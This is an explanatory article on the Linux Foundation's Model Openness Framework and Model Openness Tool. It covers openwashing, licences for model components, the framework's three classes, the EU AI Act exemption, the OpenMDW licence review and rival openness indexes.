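# The Model Openness Framework and the Model Openness Tool

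## Openwashing and the origin of the framework

The Model Openness Framework (MOF) is a scheme for classifying publicly released AI models. It places a release in one of three classes, or in none, according to which parts of the model the developer has published and under which licences. LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's AI arm, introduced the scheme in 2024 along with the Model Openness Tool (MOT), a website that applies it to particular models and lists the results. The scheme is needed because the meaning of "open" is disputed. Developers routinely call their models "open" or "open source", and the label may cover a complete scientific release or a single downloadable file with conditions attached.

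### The parts of a model

In ordinary software, the source code is nearly everything a developer has to share. An AI model has more parts, and each lets an outsider do something different.

The *architecture* is the code that defines the model's structure, that is, its layers and the connections between them. Someone with only the architecture can study the design but has no working model, because everything the model has learned is in the *weights*. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. Someone with both parts and enough hardware can run the model privately and fine-tune it, which means training it further for their own purpose. However, engineers can learn very little from the weights about how they were produced. They need the *training code* to examine and debug the training procedure or try it on other material.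 To repeat the original training, they also need the original *data*.

Data also matters for scrutiny. *Rethinking open source generative AI*, by Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) of Radboud University in the Netherlands, gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose training images outsiders could inspect. Audits of such image collections found pornography, misogyny, harmful stereotypes and legal problems. The last component is *documentation*, which includes a model card with intended uses and known risks, a data card on the make-up of the dataset, and a technical report. A prospective user can learn from these what the developer believes the model is good for and how it scored on tests. To check the scores, the user also needs the evaluation code and data.

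### Open source, source-available and open-weight

By default, copyright gives the author control of a work. With an open source licence, the author gives up most of that control and grants everyone four freedoms: to use the work for any purpose, to study it, to modify it, and to share it, changed or unchanged. A licence that withholds any of these freedoms from any group is not open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, maintains the ten-point Open Source Definition for software and approves licences that satisfy it, such as MIT and Apache 2.0.

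*Source-available* describes work that people can obtain and read but may use only under restrictions. *Open-weight* means that anyone can download a model's weights, regardless of the licence or the model's other parts. A model can therefore be both open-weight and source-available.

In *The Model Openness Framework*, the paper that introduced the MOF, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) use two language models to show the difference between open and source-available. GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, is open because it has the Apache 2.0 licence. BLOOM, from the BigScience collaboration, is only source-available because its OpenRAIL licence restricts use. Yet Liesenfeld and Dingemanse placed BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM tuned to follow instructions, near the top of their own ranking, because its makers had documented their code and data in unusual detail. The two judgements are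 compatible because the first is about permission and the second is about disclosure. The MOF uses the term *openness* for whether a part's licence is open, and *completeness* for how many parts the developer has released.

### Two forms of openwashing

Openwashing means presenting a model as open or open source when its licence or missing parts contradict the claim. According to LF AI & Data, some developers attach restrictions to what looks like an open source licence, and others leave out crucial components such as datasets and documentation.

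Meta's language model Llama 2, released in July 2023, is the best-known case of a restrictive licence. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, praised open source in the announcement. Fortune (2023) found that the terms required any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence. The terms also barred users from using Llama 2 to improve other large language models. The Open Source Initiative, in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, objected that the terms broke points 5 and 6 of its definition, which forbid discrimination against persons or groups and against fields of endeavour. The user threshold can have affected only a handful of very large companies, but Meta's acceptable use policy applied to everyone and ruled out whole areas such as critical infrastructure. The OSI objected to Meta calling the result open source, not to its wish to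 hold off competitors. It made the same complaint about the Llama 3 series in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*.

Llama 2 is also an example of a release with missing components. Meta described the training data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" and said little more, as Liesenfeld and Dingemanse point out. It also withheld the set of over a million human comparisons it used to tune the model's answers. A better licence would not have fixed this, because a developer can release the weights under Apache 2.0, satisfy the OSI's rules for licences, and still withhold everything that would explain where the weights came from. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse expected this practice to become a major means of openwashing.

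Of the two charges, the one about licences has the firmer basis, because the Open Source Definition is a settled standard for them. How much a developer must publish before a model can be called open source is still disputed, and developers have reasons for withholding data, including commercial risk and legal exposure. The OSI published a definition for AI systems in October 2024, but OpenUK, a British body that promotes open technology, judges in its *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) that the definition failed to gain support and that the meaning of open source in AI remains unresolved. OpenUK thinks assessing the components separately is probably the better approach, and names the MOF as one example.

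### How common it is

The Radboud group has done the most systematic work. *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) examined 15 projects that offered more open alternatives to OpenAI's chatbot, rating each as open, partial or closed on 13 features of availability, documentation and access. Many projects had built on an existing model and inherited its undocumented data. At most half shared the data used to teach a model to follow instructions through human feedback, and none had a peer-reviewed paper. The paper also found that Falcon, a family of models that its makers advertised as ready for commercial use, incorporated material from Baize, a project whose terms prohibited commercial use. All 15 projects were still considerably more open than ChatGPT.

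For the 2024 survey, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse assessed 40 text generators and six image generators and raised the number of features to 14. An open feature earned one point, a partly open one earned half a point and a closed one earned nothing. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators offered little beyond their weights, and Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere were all in the lower ranks. *How Open Are Open Models?*, a summary of the survey, reports that OLMo 7B Instruct from the Allen Institute for AI had 12 fully open features, while the chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 had none. The researchers picked systems that people describe as open, so the survey is direct evidence of whether that label is accurate. The exact ranking is less reliable as evidence because all features count equally, so a peer-reviewed paper earns as much as the training data. The researchers note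 that other weightings are possible. But the finding that the best-known developers disclose little about their data does not depend on the scoring.

Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024), in *The AI Community Building the Future?*, collected records of 348,181 models and 65,761 datasets in October 2023 from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them. They found no licence on 64.67% of the models and 72.13% of the datasets. White and colleagues cite these figures as a sign of how little openness there is. The figures show widespread neglect, but they are weak evidence of openwashing. About 71% of the models had no recorded downloads in the previous 30 days, and 87% had a single contributor. Somebody who uploads an experiment and forgets to choose a licence leaves others without clear permission to use it, but has not claimed that it is open source.

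Licence labels can also be unreliable. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 models and 1,015 datasets that were labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause) and used in working software. These licences require anyone who passes the work on to include the licence text and the copyright notice, but 95.8% of the models and 96.5% of the datasets lacked the full text. The legal effect is uncertain, and most of these developers presumably meant what the label said, but without the text, users cannot show that they have the permission they rely on. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in 35.5% of the cases where an application used a model, the application's developers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

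Models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). The study analysed 2.2 billion downloads, and trained annotators recorded details, including data sources, for 2,875 of the most popular models. Because the measure is based on downloads, it reflects what users chose as well as what developers published.

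In the most recent check, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, reviewed sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). It concluded that none came with the "data recipe" that the OSI's definition asks for. However, Mozilla appears to conflate the OSI's two definitions. Its note to the chart lists the ten points of the software definition, none of which concerns training data. Only the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), the OSI's separate test for AI systems, requires a description of the data. Mozilla's main finding therefore makes sense only against the OSAID, and it is unclear which standard Mozilla used for the rest of the comparison.

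The sixteen did not necessarily all have restrictive licences. The Open Source Initiative notes in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that it has approved the licences of half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report. Mozilla also allows for exceptions in its selection, and in its introduction it praises a Swiss public consortium that released a model with its weights, data and training code.

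### What the label is worth in Europe

European law gives companies a reason beyond reputation to call their models open source. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, a category that includes most models that generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of an open source model may be exempt from three of these duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model and, for providers outside the EU, appointing a representative there. The provider must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The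 Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since 2 August 2026, but providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, working from a February 2024 draft, warned that such an exemption would make open source status highly attractive and that companies would lobby for a definition based on the licence alone. The Commission's guidelines have since made the licence test strict. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that a licence does not qualify if it lacks any of the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute. The provider also may not make money from the model. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), this rules out dual licensing and access in exchange for user data, but permits purely optional paid services.

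A licence with use restrictions like Llama 2's would seem to fail this test. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the architecture and usage, but the exemption does not require the training code or training data. A developer who releases weights under Apache 2.0 but withholds the training code and data can therefore qualify, provided the model falls below the systemic-risk threshold. The exemption discourages developers from presenting models with restrictive licences as open, but does much less to discourage them from doing so when components are missing.

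### How the framework arose

The MOF came out of the Generative AI Commons, a forum for open science and open source in AI within LF AI & Data. LF AI & Data's *The MOF in a Nutshell* describes the familiar problems of home-made licences with ambiguous terms, scattered documentation, and missing datasets, training code and benchmarks. White and colleagues attribute part of this to honest confusion. Open source licences cover code, but weights are data, and many developers do not realise that a licence written for one may fit the other badly. A scheme that assigned a suitable kind of licence to each part of a model could therefore be a guide for developers as well as a check on them.

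The paper first appeared in March 2024 and has seven authors. Matt White and Ibrahim Haddad were at the Linux Foundation, Cailean Osborne at the University of Oxford and Xiao-Yang Yanglet Liu at Columbia University. Ahmed Abdelmonsef, Sachin Mathew Varghese and Arnaud Le Hors belonged to the Generative AI Commons, and Le Hors also worked for IBM. Osborne also co-wrote the Hugging Face count. The seven chose to examine components that resemble the features in the Radboud surveys, as Liesenfeld and Dingemanse noted, but they rejected a calculated score. They argued that fixed classes, each with a list of required components, would give developers clearer guidance on what to release.

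A later 2024 revision of the paper lists 17 components, while early descriptions list 16. That same year, LF AI & Data released a beta version of the MOT at the AI_dev Europe conference in Paris. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, listed *The Model Openness Framework* in 2025 with an abstract that also mentions OpenMDW, a new permissive licence for AI models. The market research firm Forrester (2025) now sells its clients a different scheme under the same name.

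## How the framework grades a release

To grade a release under the MOF, a person checks its completeness (which components the developer has published) and its openness (which licence each component carries).

### Completeness and openness

White and colleagues define completeness as the availability of the main products of a model's development, from the training data to the test results. They define openness as a yes-or-no property of each component's licence. They use two terms because a developer who calls a model "open" may mean that the licences are permissive, that anyone can download the files, that datasets come with the weights, or that the documentation is thorough, and users cannot tell which.

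Neither term, as the paper defines it, covers thoroughness. *MOT* (Le Hors, 2026), a slide presentation by one of the paper's seven authors, defines completeness more ambitiously, saying that each element should be thorough and usable without further context. The rules, however, don't test for this. They recommend that a model card cover intended uses, risks and evaluation, but require only that it exist and have an open licence, so a perfunctory card counts as much as a careful one.

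The MOF's three classes rank releases by how much the developer has included, and White and colleagues deny that they are degrees of openness. The framework follows the open source tradition, in which a program either has an open source licence or does not, and one essential part without such a licence disqualifies the whole. A release must have open licences to qualify for any class, so a Class I release is more complete than a Class III release but no more open. The paper is not quite consistent about this, since it elsewhere describes the MOF as classifying models "at increasing degrees of openness", but the grading rules treat openness as all-or-nothing.

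### The three classes

Each class includes everything in the class below it. A release must have every required component of a class to qualify.

| Class | Required components | Optional components | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class III, Open Model | Architecture; final weights; technical report or research paper; evaluation results; model card; data card | Sample outputs | Use, modify and redistribute the model; fine-tune it; build a product on it |
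| Class II, Open Tooling | All of Class III, plus training, validation and testing code; inference code; evaluation code; evaluation data | Supporting libraries and tools | Study and debug the training procedure; check benchmark claims; make the model run more efficiently |
| Class I, Open Science | All of Class II, plus research paper; training datasets; data preprocessing code; intermediate weights | Model metadata | Audit the whole process; explore the data; reproduce a similar model |

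Inference code runs the finished model, and preprocessing code cleans and formats the data before training. Intermediate weights are the model's weights saved at earlier stages of training, which show how the model developed. The framework requires inference code only from Class II upwards, so someone who downloads a Class III model may have to find or write it.

A single document can cover more than one component. Evaluation results can appear in the technical report or the model card, and a sufficiently detailed technical report can replace the research paper even in Class I. A developer who tests a model on a standard public benchmark can name the benchmark and its version instead of including a copy. It is less clear whether supporting libraries are required. White and colleagues call them optional when describing Class II, as does Le Hors, but the paper's detailed rules require developers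 to include any libraries they wrote themselves.

The table has 17 entries if the research paper, which can replace the technical report in Class III, is counted only under Class I. The MOF paper gets this total by counting final and intermediate weights separately. It also requires a configuration file listing the release's contents and their licences, but does not count it. Le Hors also lists 17 components, but he counts the weights once and includes the configuration file. Some passages of the MOF paper give 16, which counts the weights once and leaves out the file. These differences do not affect which class a release earns.

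### Licences for code, data and documentation

Code for the architecture, training, inference, evaluation and preprocessing must have an OSI-approved licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. For documentation, White and colleagues prefer CC-BY-4.0, a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution, but they accept other permissive content licences. For evaluation data and weights, they prefer CDLA-Permissive-2.0, a Linux Foundation licence for data. Sample outputs should carry no restrictions where the law permits.

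Le Hors reduces these rules to two. Every component must have an open licence, and that licence should suit the component's type. The second rule is only a recommendation, and this matters most for weights.

The argument for giving weights a data licence is that they are data, and most permissive software licences do not mention data or address the right to modify and redistribute a model's parameters. White and colleagues worry that a developer could exploit this gap by demanding royalties once many people depend on a model. *Simplifying AI Model Licensing with OpenMDW* (Caldeira, 2025) adds that the people who wrote software licences did not have privacy or data rights in mind.

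The danger of using software licences for weights is hypothetical. White and colleagues call it an untested legal grey area, and they still accept any OSI-approved licence for weights. A stricter rule would have excluded many of the releases the framework is meant to encourage, because developers commonly apply Apache 2.0 or MIT to everything they release.

### The exception for training data

Only training datasets are exempt from the requirement for open licences. In Class I, the developer must supply the data used to train the model, including any fine-tuning data, but may do so under any licence or none. The paper recommends an open licence and says developers should document limits on sharing due to privacy or sensitivity. Developers can also link to curated raw datasets elsewhere if they publish the preprocessing code.

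However, White and colleagues write in their discussion of limitations that the MOF "requires data to be open using an open license". This contradicts the description of Class I, the detailed rule for datasets and the list of acceptable licences, all of which allow data without an open licence. These three passages are more specific and agree with one another, so they are the better guide to what Class I requires. The contradiction has persisted, though, with Le Hors stating the open-licence requirement without any exception.

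The paper does not explain the exception. A plausible reason is that large training sets contain text and images that belong to other people, and a developer cannot grant rights over them. If the rule were strict, very few large language models could reach Class I. Because of the exception, the highest class does not guarantee the four freedoms for every component. A researcher may be able to inspect a Class I dataset for bias but have no permission to republish it or train another model on it.

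### A worked example

Suppose a university laboratory releases a language model called Heron. It releases the architecture code under Apache 2.0 and the final weights under CDLA-Permissive-2.0. It also publishes a technical report with evaluation results, a model card and a data card, all under CC-BY-4.0. Heron earns Class III because these are the six components that class requires. The laboratory has not supplied sample outputs, but these are optional. Without the data card, Heron would not qualify for any class.

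Some months later the laboratory adds its training and inference code under Apache 2.0. This makes Heron more useful, but it remains in Class III because two Class II components are missing. It reaches Class II when the laboratory publishes its evaluation code under Apache 2.0 and its own test questions under CC-BY-4.0.

The university's lawyers then insist on a new licence for the weights that forbids their use in surveillance. The weights are a required component of Class III, and both higher classes build on Class III, so Heron no longer qualifies for any class. Its documentation and code have not changed, and a researcher can learn just as much from them.

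If the restriction had applied to the evaluation code instead, the result would be less certain. Under one step of the paper's procedure, a model with incompatible licences cannot be classified. The next step assigns the highest class whose required components all have open licences, which would return Heron to Class III. Class III fits better with the rest of the rules. White and colleagues let a developer withdraw a component and accept a lower class, and they tell developers to leave components with restrictive licences out of the configuration file. If the restriction made Heron unclassifiable, the laboratory would be better off deleting the evaluation code than publishing it with a restriction.

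### GPT-J, BLOOM and the cost of a strict rule

Irene Solaiman classed both GPT-J and BLOOM as open in an earlier scheme, her gradient of release methods (2023). White and colleagues accept only GPT-J as open and call BLOOM source-available because of the same strict rule about licences.

These are verdicts on licences, and the paper does not assign either model a class. Calling GPT-J "open" because of its licence is looser than the rule for Class III, under which a release that lacks any required component "cannot be considered open". To satisfy that rule, GPT-J would need the required documentation as well as its licence.

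One objection to the framework is that it can rank a richly documented release below a sparse one. A developer that publishes its data, training code and a long research paper can receive no class because of a single use restriction on the weights, while another that publishes only the Class III minimum can pass. BLOOM is a real example of the problem, since Liesenfeld and Dingemanse ranked its close relative BLOOMZ near the top for disclosure.

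How serious this is depends on what the user needs. An auditor who wants to know what went into a model would learn more from the documented release, so for that purpose the framework ranks the two releases in the wrong order. But a company that wants to build a product needs permission, which documentation cannot provide. The framework puts permission first. If it let good documentation make up for a restrictive licence, users could no longer tell from a model's class what they may do with it, and "open" would become ambiguous again.

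Still, the strict rule discards information, because "no class" covers both a well-documented model with one restriction and a bare file of weights with no licence. White and colleagues concede that a simple classification may miss nuances. Anyone comparing models for research therefore needs the list of components as well as the class.

### One licence for the whole release

A developer who follows the licence recommendations will usually need at least three licences to cover code, data and documentation. The developer must include the text of each licence and record in the configuration file which components it covers. *For Approval*, the Linux Foundation's submission to the OSI (Dolan, 2026), says that academic researchers who wanted to adopt the MOF found this complicated and asked for one licence that would cover everything.

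The Linux Foundation and the PyTorch Foundation responded in 2025 with the OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights) licence. It covers one or more models and any related data, documentation and software that the developer provides under it. Recipients may use these materials without restriction under the developer's copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights. If they pass the materials on, they must keep the licence text and any notices of copyright or origin. OpenMDW places no conditions on a model's outputs, whereas Llama 2's terms barred users from using its outputs to improve other language models.

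Caldeira explains that OpenMDW settles a release's openness but not its completeness. It gives a permissive licence to whatever the developer includes, but does not require anything in particular. A file of weights released under OpenMDW with no documentation will earn no class. The licence is also limited on openness, because developers can grant only the rights they hold, as Dolan acknowledges, and the text makes users responsible for clearing the rights of others. Putting OpenMDW on a collection of web pages, for example, does not give anyone permission from the people who wrote them.

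Version 1.1 appeared on 28 May 2026, when NVIDIA announced that it would use the licence for future releases in four of its model families. In mid-August, Dolan listed 19 NVIDIA models, six Arcee AI models and Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 models under version 1.1. ByteDance had used version 1.0 for its Seed-X models. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), a post on the licence's website, counted 48 groups of models from 12 groups of publishers by the end of August. These are a tiny share of the models on Hugging Face, but they include releases from some large developers.

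OpenMDW also poses a problem under the 2024 paper's rules, which accept only OSI-approved licences for code. The OSI had not approved OpenMDW when these developers adopted it. Read literally, the rules would deny a class to a release whose architecture code was licensed only under OpenMDW, even though the Linux Foundation designed OpenMDW to work with the MOF. Le Hors avoids the problem by defining an open licence by the rights it grants, without requiring OSI approval.

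### The review by the Open Source Initiative

The Linux Foundation submitted version 1.1 to the OSI for approval on 13 August 2026. Most of the debate has been about a clause that removes all rights under the licence from anyone who sues claiming that the Model Materials infringe a patent or copyright, unless they are responding to a similar suit that someone else brought first. Version 1.0 applied this penalty only to patent suits. The Linux Foundation added copyright after feedback from corporate legal teams.

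Richard Fontana of Red Hat, a former OSI board member, objected within an hour. Fontana (2026), in *For Approval*, gives the example of an open source developer who believes a model trained on their code is producing copies of it. If the developer sues, they lose their licence to the model and to any related code that came with it. Fontana knew of no OSI-approved licence that worked this way. Fleming (2026), in *For Approval*, adds that people can inspect source code to see whether it infringes their copyright, but cannot do this with a model.

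In the Linux Foundation's main reply, a week later, Dolan cites the OCLC Research Public License 2.0, an OSI-approved licence that ends when a user sues a contributor for any intellectual property infringement. He argues that a developer who sues over a model gives up very little, because the developer still owns the code, can seek damages and can ask a court to stop distribution of the model. If the suit succeeds, the model will probably be withdrawn from everyone anyway. Dolan also rejects an exception for suits brought in good faith, because every plaintiff claims good faith and a licence provides no way to judge motives.

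This reply answers part of the objection by showing that the clause has a precedent and leaves the developer's own rights intact. But a developer whose work depends on the model would lose permission to use it at the start of the case, perhaps years before a ruling, even if their claim was strong. The clause could therefore deter some justified suits.

Fontana also worried about how far the penalty extends. The definition of Model Materials can include several models, so he asked whether a suit over one might end a user's rights to documentation for another. He suggested this could conflict with point 9 of the Open Source Definition, which forbids a licence from restricting other software distributed alongside the licensed work. Dolan answered that the clause covers only materials provided together under one agreement, and that these materials are the licensed work itself. He agreed that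 developers should make the boundaries of a release clear, but proposed doing this through guidance rather than changing the text.

By late August the participants had narrowed the dispute. Some established licences, including version 3 of the GNU General Public License, already end a user's copyright permissions if the user brings a patent suit. McCoy Smith, another participant, asked why a copyright suit should be different, and Fontana agreed that this was the central part of the problem. One difference is that open source developers rely on copyright to enforce their own licences, so a penalty for copyright suits can fall on the people open source licensing is supposed to protect.

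The two sides also disagree about how the OSI should judge a licence. Dolan argues that the Open Source Definition has no rule about what may end a licence, so the critics are in effect asking to amend it. Fontana replies that the OSI's published process also requires a licence to "provide software freedom", and that earlier approvals do not bind the OSI. By this standard, the OSI could reject OpenMDW without finding that it breaks any of the definition's ten points.

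The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had not announced a decision by mid-September. Its executive director, Duane O'Brien, wrote in the OSI's *Linux's 35th Anniversary and the Open Frontier* (2026) that the organisation had encouraged the submission and needed to learn whether its software licences and procedures suit AI models. He expected the process to be "messy".

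## The Model Openness Tool and its ratings

A developer can work out a model's class by hand or enter the release's details into the Model Openness Tool (MOT), a web form that applies the MOF's rules. Suppose the university laboratory from the earlier example enters Heron before the lawyers intervene, when its release meets the Class II requirements.

### From the form to the public record

The form begins with the model's name, producer and type, according to LF AI & Data's *Model Openness Tool*, the instructions published with the software. The default licences come next, with one for the whole release and one each for code, data and documentation. The laboratory enters Apache 2.0 for code, CDLA-Permissive-2.0 for data and CC-BY-4.0 for documentation. It then marks each component it has released. If a component has its own licence, the laboratory enters that too, and it can add the locations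 of the component and the licence file.

The tool uses a component's own licence if one is listed. Otherwise, it uses the default for the component's type or, if that is also blank, the default for the whole release. If all three are blank, the component has no licence and counts as not open. Heron's weights have no separate entry, so the tool assigns them the data licence, CDLA-Permissive-2.0.

The defaults save work, but they can hide an exception. When the lawyers forbid the use of Heron's weights for surveillance, the laboratory has to enter the new licence for the weights themselves. If it forgets, the tool will still apply CDLA-Permissive-2.0 to them, and Heron will keep a class it no longer qualifies for.

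The tool then checks each licence. An open licence passes if it suits the component's type, and passes with a warning if it is meant for another type of material. A restrictive or missing licence fails. This is more lenient than LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), a short statement of the MOF's requirements, which allows only OSI-approved licences for code. Creative Commons licences are not OSI-approved. If the laboratory had released Heron's training code under CC-BY-4.0, it would have violated the specification, but the tool would have shown only a warning.

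The tool's instructions also omit the MOF's exception for training data, although the specification keeps it. The instructions treat unlicensed components as not open and do not list datasets among the special cases.

The special cases they do list are documents that can replace one another, such as a detailed technical report in place of a research paper. The model card can also contain the information that would otherwise go in a data card, an exception the specification added to the 2024 paper's rules. Heron could therefore have reached Class III without a separate data card. When one document replaces another, the developer usually has to mark the missing one as included, or the tool will treat it as unreleased.

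The results page gives the class and, according to White and colleagues, sorts the components into those with valid licences, those with invalid licences and those that are unreleased. Heron's page shows Class II, with the training datasets, preprocessing code and intermediate weights among the unreleased components. Few fields are compulsory, so the laboratory can get a provisional result and add more later. LF AI & Data's *Model Openness Framework (MOF)*, on the tool's website, describes the result as a score based on "how well each item is met". This is misleading because the form records only whether a component exists and which licence it has.

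To publish the result, the laboratory logs in to GitHub, the code-hosting site, and presses a button. The tool saves the answers as a data file and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the file to the tool's public repository. The laboratory can also download the file and submit it by hand. Once Heron is in the registry, its page includes a badge that the laboratory can display on GitHub and Hugging Face, with a link to the full record. Anyone can propose a new entry or a correction in the same way.

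### What the registry shows

Le Hors said at the Open Source Summit North America in May 2026 that many models in the registry do not qualify even for Class III. Joe Brockmeier reported the talk for the Linux news site LWN in *MOT: a tool to fight openwashing in AI* (May 2026).

A model's presence in the registry therefore does not show that it is open. Le Hors's remark also does not measure how common openwashing is, because the registry contains whatever people have chosen to enter, including models whose developers may never have claimed an MOF class.

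### Aquila-VL-2B, the first Class I model

LF AI & Data announced that Aquila-VL-2B was the first model to reach Class I. The model answers questions about images and comes from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a Chinese non-profit laboratory. BAAI's first submission failed, possibly because it lacked the intermediate weights that Class I requires, and a revised one passed. According to the model card, BAAI (2024) released the model, its dataset and a technical report on 25 October, but did not release the intermediate weights until 19 November.

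BAAI built the model by joining two existing ones, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for language and Google's SigLIP for images, and training the combination on Infinity-MM, a collection of about 40 million pairs of images and text. BAAI published Infinity-MM, and the model card lists two more BAAI datasets. The card does not list the data that Alibaba and Google used to train the original models, and neither company appears to have published it.

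The MOF's wording counts against Aquila-VL-2B's Class I rating. The specification requires the developer to provide "the datasets used to develop the model" and defines training data as data used for any form of training, "including pre-training". Pre-training is the long first stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. Aquila-VL-2B presumably owes most of its language ability to Qwen's pre-training, so the requirement seems to cover the data used in that stage.

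Arguably, a narrower reading applies, and BAAI had to publish only the data for its own training. The MOF's configuration file has a field for the model a release derives from, so the framework evidently allows for derived models. White and colleagues also place "model provenance" outside the framework's scope. But their definitions fit derived models badly. They define a model producer as the originator of the foundation model and count anyone who fine-tunes somebody else's model as a consumer. They seem to have had in mind developers who start from scratch, and they don't specify how much of a base model's history a derived model must include.

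The strict reading fits Class I better because the class is meant to let outsiders audit a model from end to end. Nobody can do that for Aquila-VL-2B without the training data for Qwen and SigLIP. Researchers can inspect Infinity-MM and repeat BAAI's own training from the same starting weights, but even Infinity-MM is hard to trace completely because BAAI generated part of it with other models. The rating fairly describes BAAI's contribution but overstates how much of the model's origin is public.

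Under a strict rule, no model built on a base with undisclosed data could qualify for Class I, however thoroughly its own developer had documented the later training. Small laboratories that cannot afford to pre-train a model would find it very hard to reach the highest class.

### Self-reporting and its safeguards

Outsiders can question Aquila-VL-2B's rating because BAAI was frank about the base models and datasets it used. If a developer were less frank, the tool could not detect the problem. White and colleagues state that the MOF relies on self-reporting and that no central authority classifies models. The developer declares the class and is responsible for that claim. LF AI & Data nevertheless captioned a picture of Aquila-VL-2B's rating in its announcement as a "certification", which implies more checking than the framework provides.

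Developers can claim a class without using the tool. The *Fully Open Source Moxin-7B Technical Report* states that the Moxin 7B language model achieves the highest MOF level, and IBM advertises its Granite models as Class III in *Granite trust, safety and security*. Either claim may well be right, but a reader who sees only the claim has no list of components to check.

Relying on developers is practical because a model's original developer knows where the required components are. In *Why and how to certify Open Source AI*, a discussion on the OSI's forum, one participant explained that outsiders who tried to assess models had trouble finding them. Automatic entry might reduce dependence on whoever fills in the form, but Brockmeier reports that it has not worked so far.

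The other safeguard is the community. Users who think an entry is wrong can file a dispute through the tool, propose a correction on GitHub or complain to the organisation that hosts the model. White and colleagues specify neither who rules on disputes nor any penalty for false claims. How well this safeguard works depends on whether people check the entries, which they are more likely to do for famous models than for obscure ones.

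Le Hors defends the system on the grounds that a false claim would damage the developer's reputation, and White and colleagues argue the same. This is partly convincing, because a badge is more precise than the words "open source", and anyone can follow its link to check whether a promised file exists and read the licence. But it is much harder to tell whether a published dataset is complete, or whether the developer trained the model on it. Public criticism also does not always change a company's behaviour, as the OSI's repeated objections to Meta's Llama licences show.

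Fear for their reputation also does little to stop developers from making honest mistakes, which are probably the more common problem. Most of the permissively labelled models that Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues examined lacked the full licence text. A developer who has left it out can still select Apache 2.0 in the form, and the tool will accept the answer.

Records can also go out of date. Osborne (2025), in *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D*, acknowledges that the MOF is complicated for developers to implement and difficult for users to understand. He warns that with so many separate licences, a change to one could go unnoticed. The registry would then show the old licence until somebody proposed a correction. A company that wants to build on a model should therefore use the record to find the licence files and then read them.

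### Two rival indexes

In two other schemes, developers do not rate their own models. The Radboud University group behind the openwashing surveys introduced the European Open Source AI Index in February 2025 (Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, 2025). It succeeded the group's first index, which had grown to more than 50 models and become unwieldy for many readers. The Artificial Analysis Openness Index, from a company that benchmarks AI models, followed in December 2025.

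| | Model Openness Tool | European Open Source AI Index | Artificial Analysis Openness Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the rating | Developers or anyone else, through a form | Radboud researchers, with outside contributions | Artificial Analysis, from developers' public information |
| Models covered | Any that someone submits | Instruction-tuned models that their makers describe as open | Both open and closed models |
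| Result | Class I, II or III, or no class | Open, partial or closed on each of 14 features | A score from 0 to 100 |
| Data behind a base model | No separate rating | A rating of its own | Limited disclosure can hold down the rating |

The European index has separate ratings for the data behind the base model and the data behind the final model, the one people use. For Aquila-VL-2B, this approach would put the published Infinity-MM data and the missing Qwen data in separate rows, so no one would have to decide which should determine a single grade.

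The European Open Source AI Index shows the opposite pattern for AquilaChat, an older BAAI language model. According to its entry, BAAI's paper thoroughly describes the pre-training data but does not explicitly mention which data BAAI used to train the model to follow instructions. An auditor would want to know about either gap, since the two kinds of data shape a model's behaviour differently.

Each judgement in the European index links to evidence and often includes a note. The researchers seek out models that companies market as open, so a developer cannot avoid a poor rating by declining to submit a form. However, a small team maintains the index, and it generally rates only the largest and newest model in a family. The researchers acknowledge that this can miss differences between model sizes, which may have different base models.

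Artificial Analysis' score combines how freely people can obtain and use a model with how much the developer has disclosed about the data and methods. The *Openness Index Methodology* warns that if a model is derived from another company's base, that base's licence or limited disclosure may constrain it. A new version gets credit only for what the developer discloses about that version, although the developer may declare that particular components have not changed.

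In one set of results, Artificial Analysis gives 89 to Olmo 3 7B Think, Olmo 3.1 32B Think and the Swiss model Apertus 70B Instruct. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and o3 score lowest, at 6. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) gave 67 to NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2, citing the detailed technical reports, open tools and datasets NVIDIA released with it. Such scores allow fine ranking, but a reader who sees only the 67 cannot tell whether the model lost points for data, code or licence terms.

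IBM's Granite shows how the schemes complement one another. IBM claims Class III for the family, which would mean that users have permission to use, modify and share the models. The European Open Source AI Index's *Granite* entry, which covers only Granite 4.0-H-Small, confirms that the weights of both the base and final models are available and that the final model has the Apache 2.0 licence. It records a mix of available and internal training datasets for both models, which corresponds to the index's middle rating, partial. The two assessments agree because Class III does not require training data. IBM's partial release of its datasets therefore neither raises nor lowers its class.

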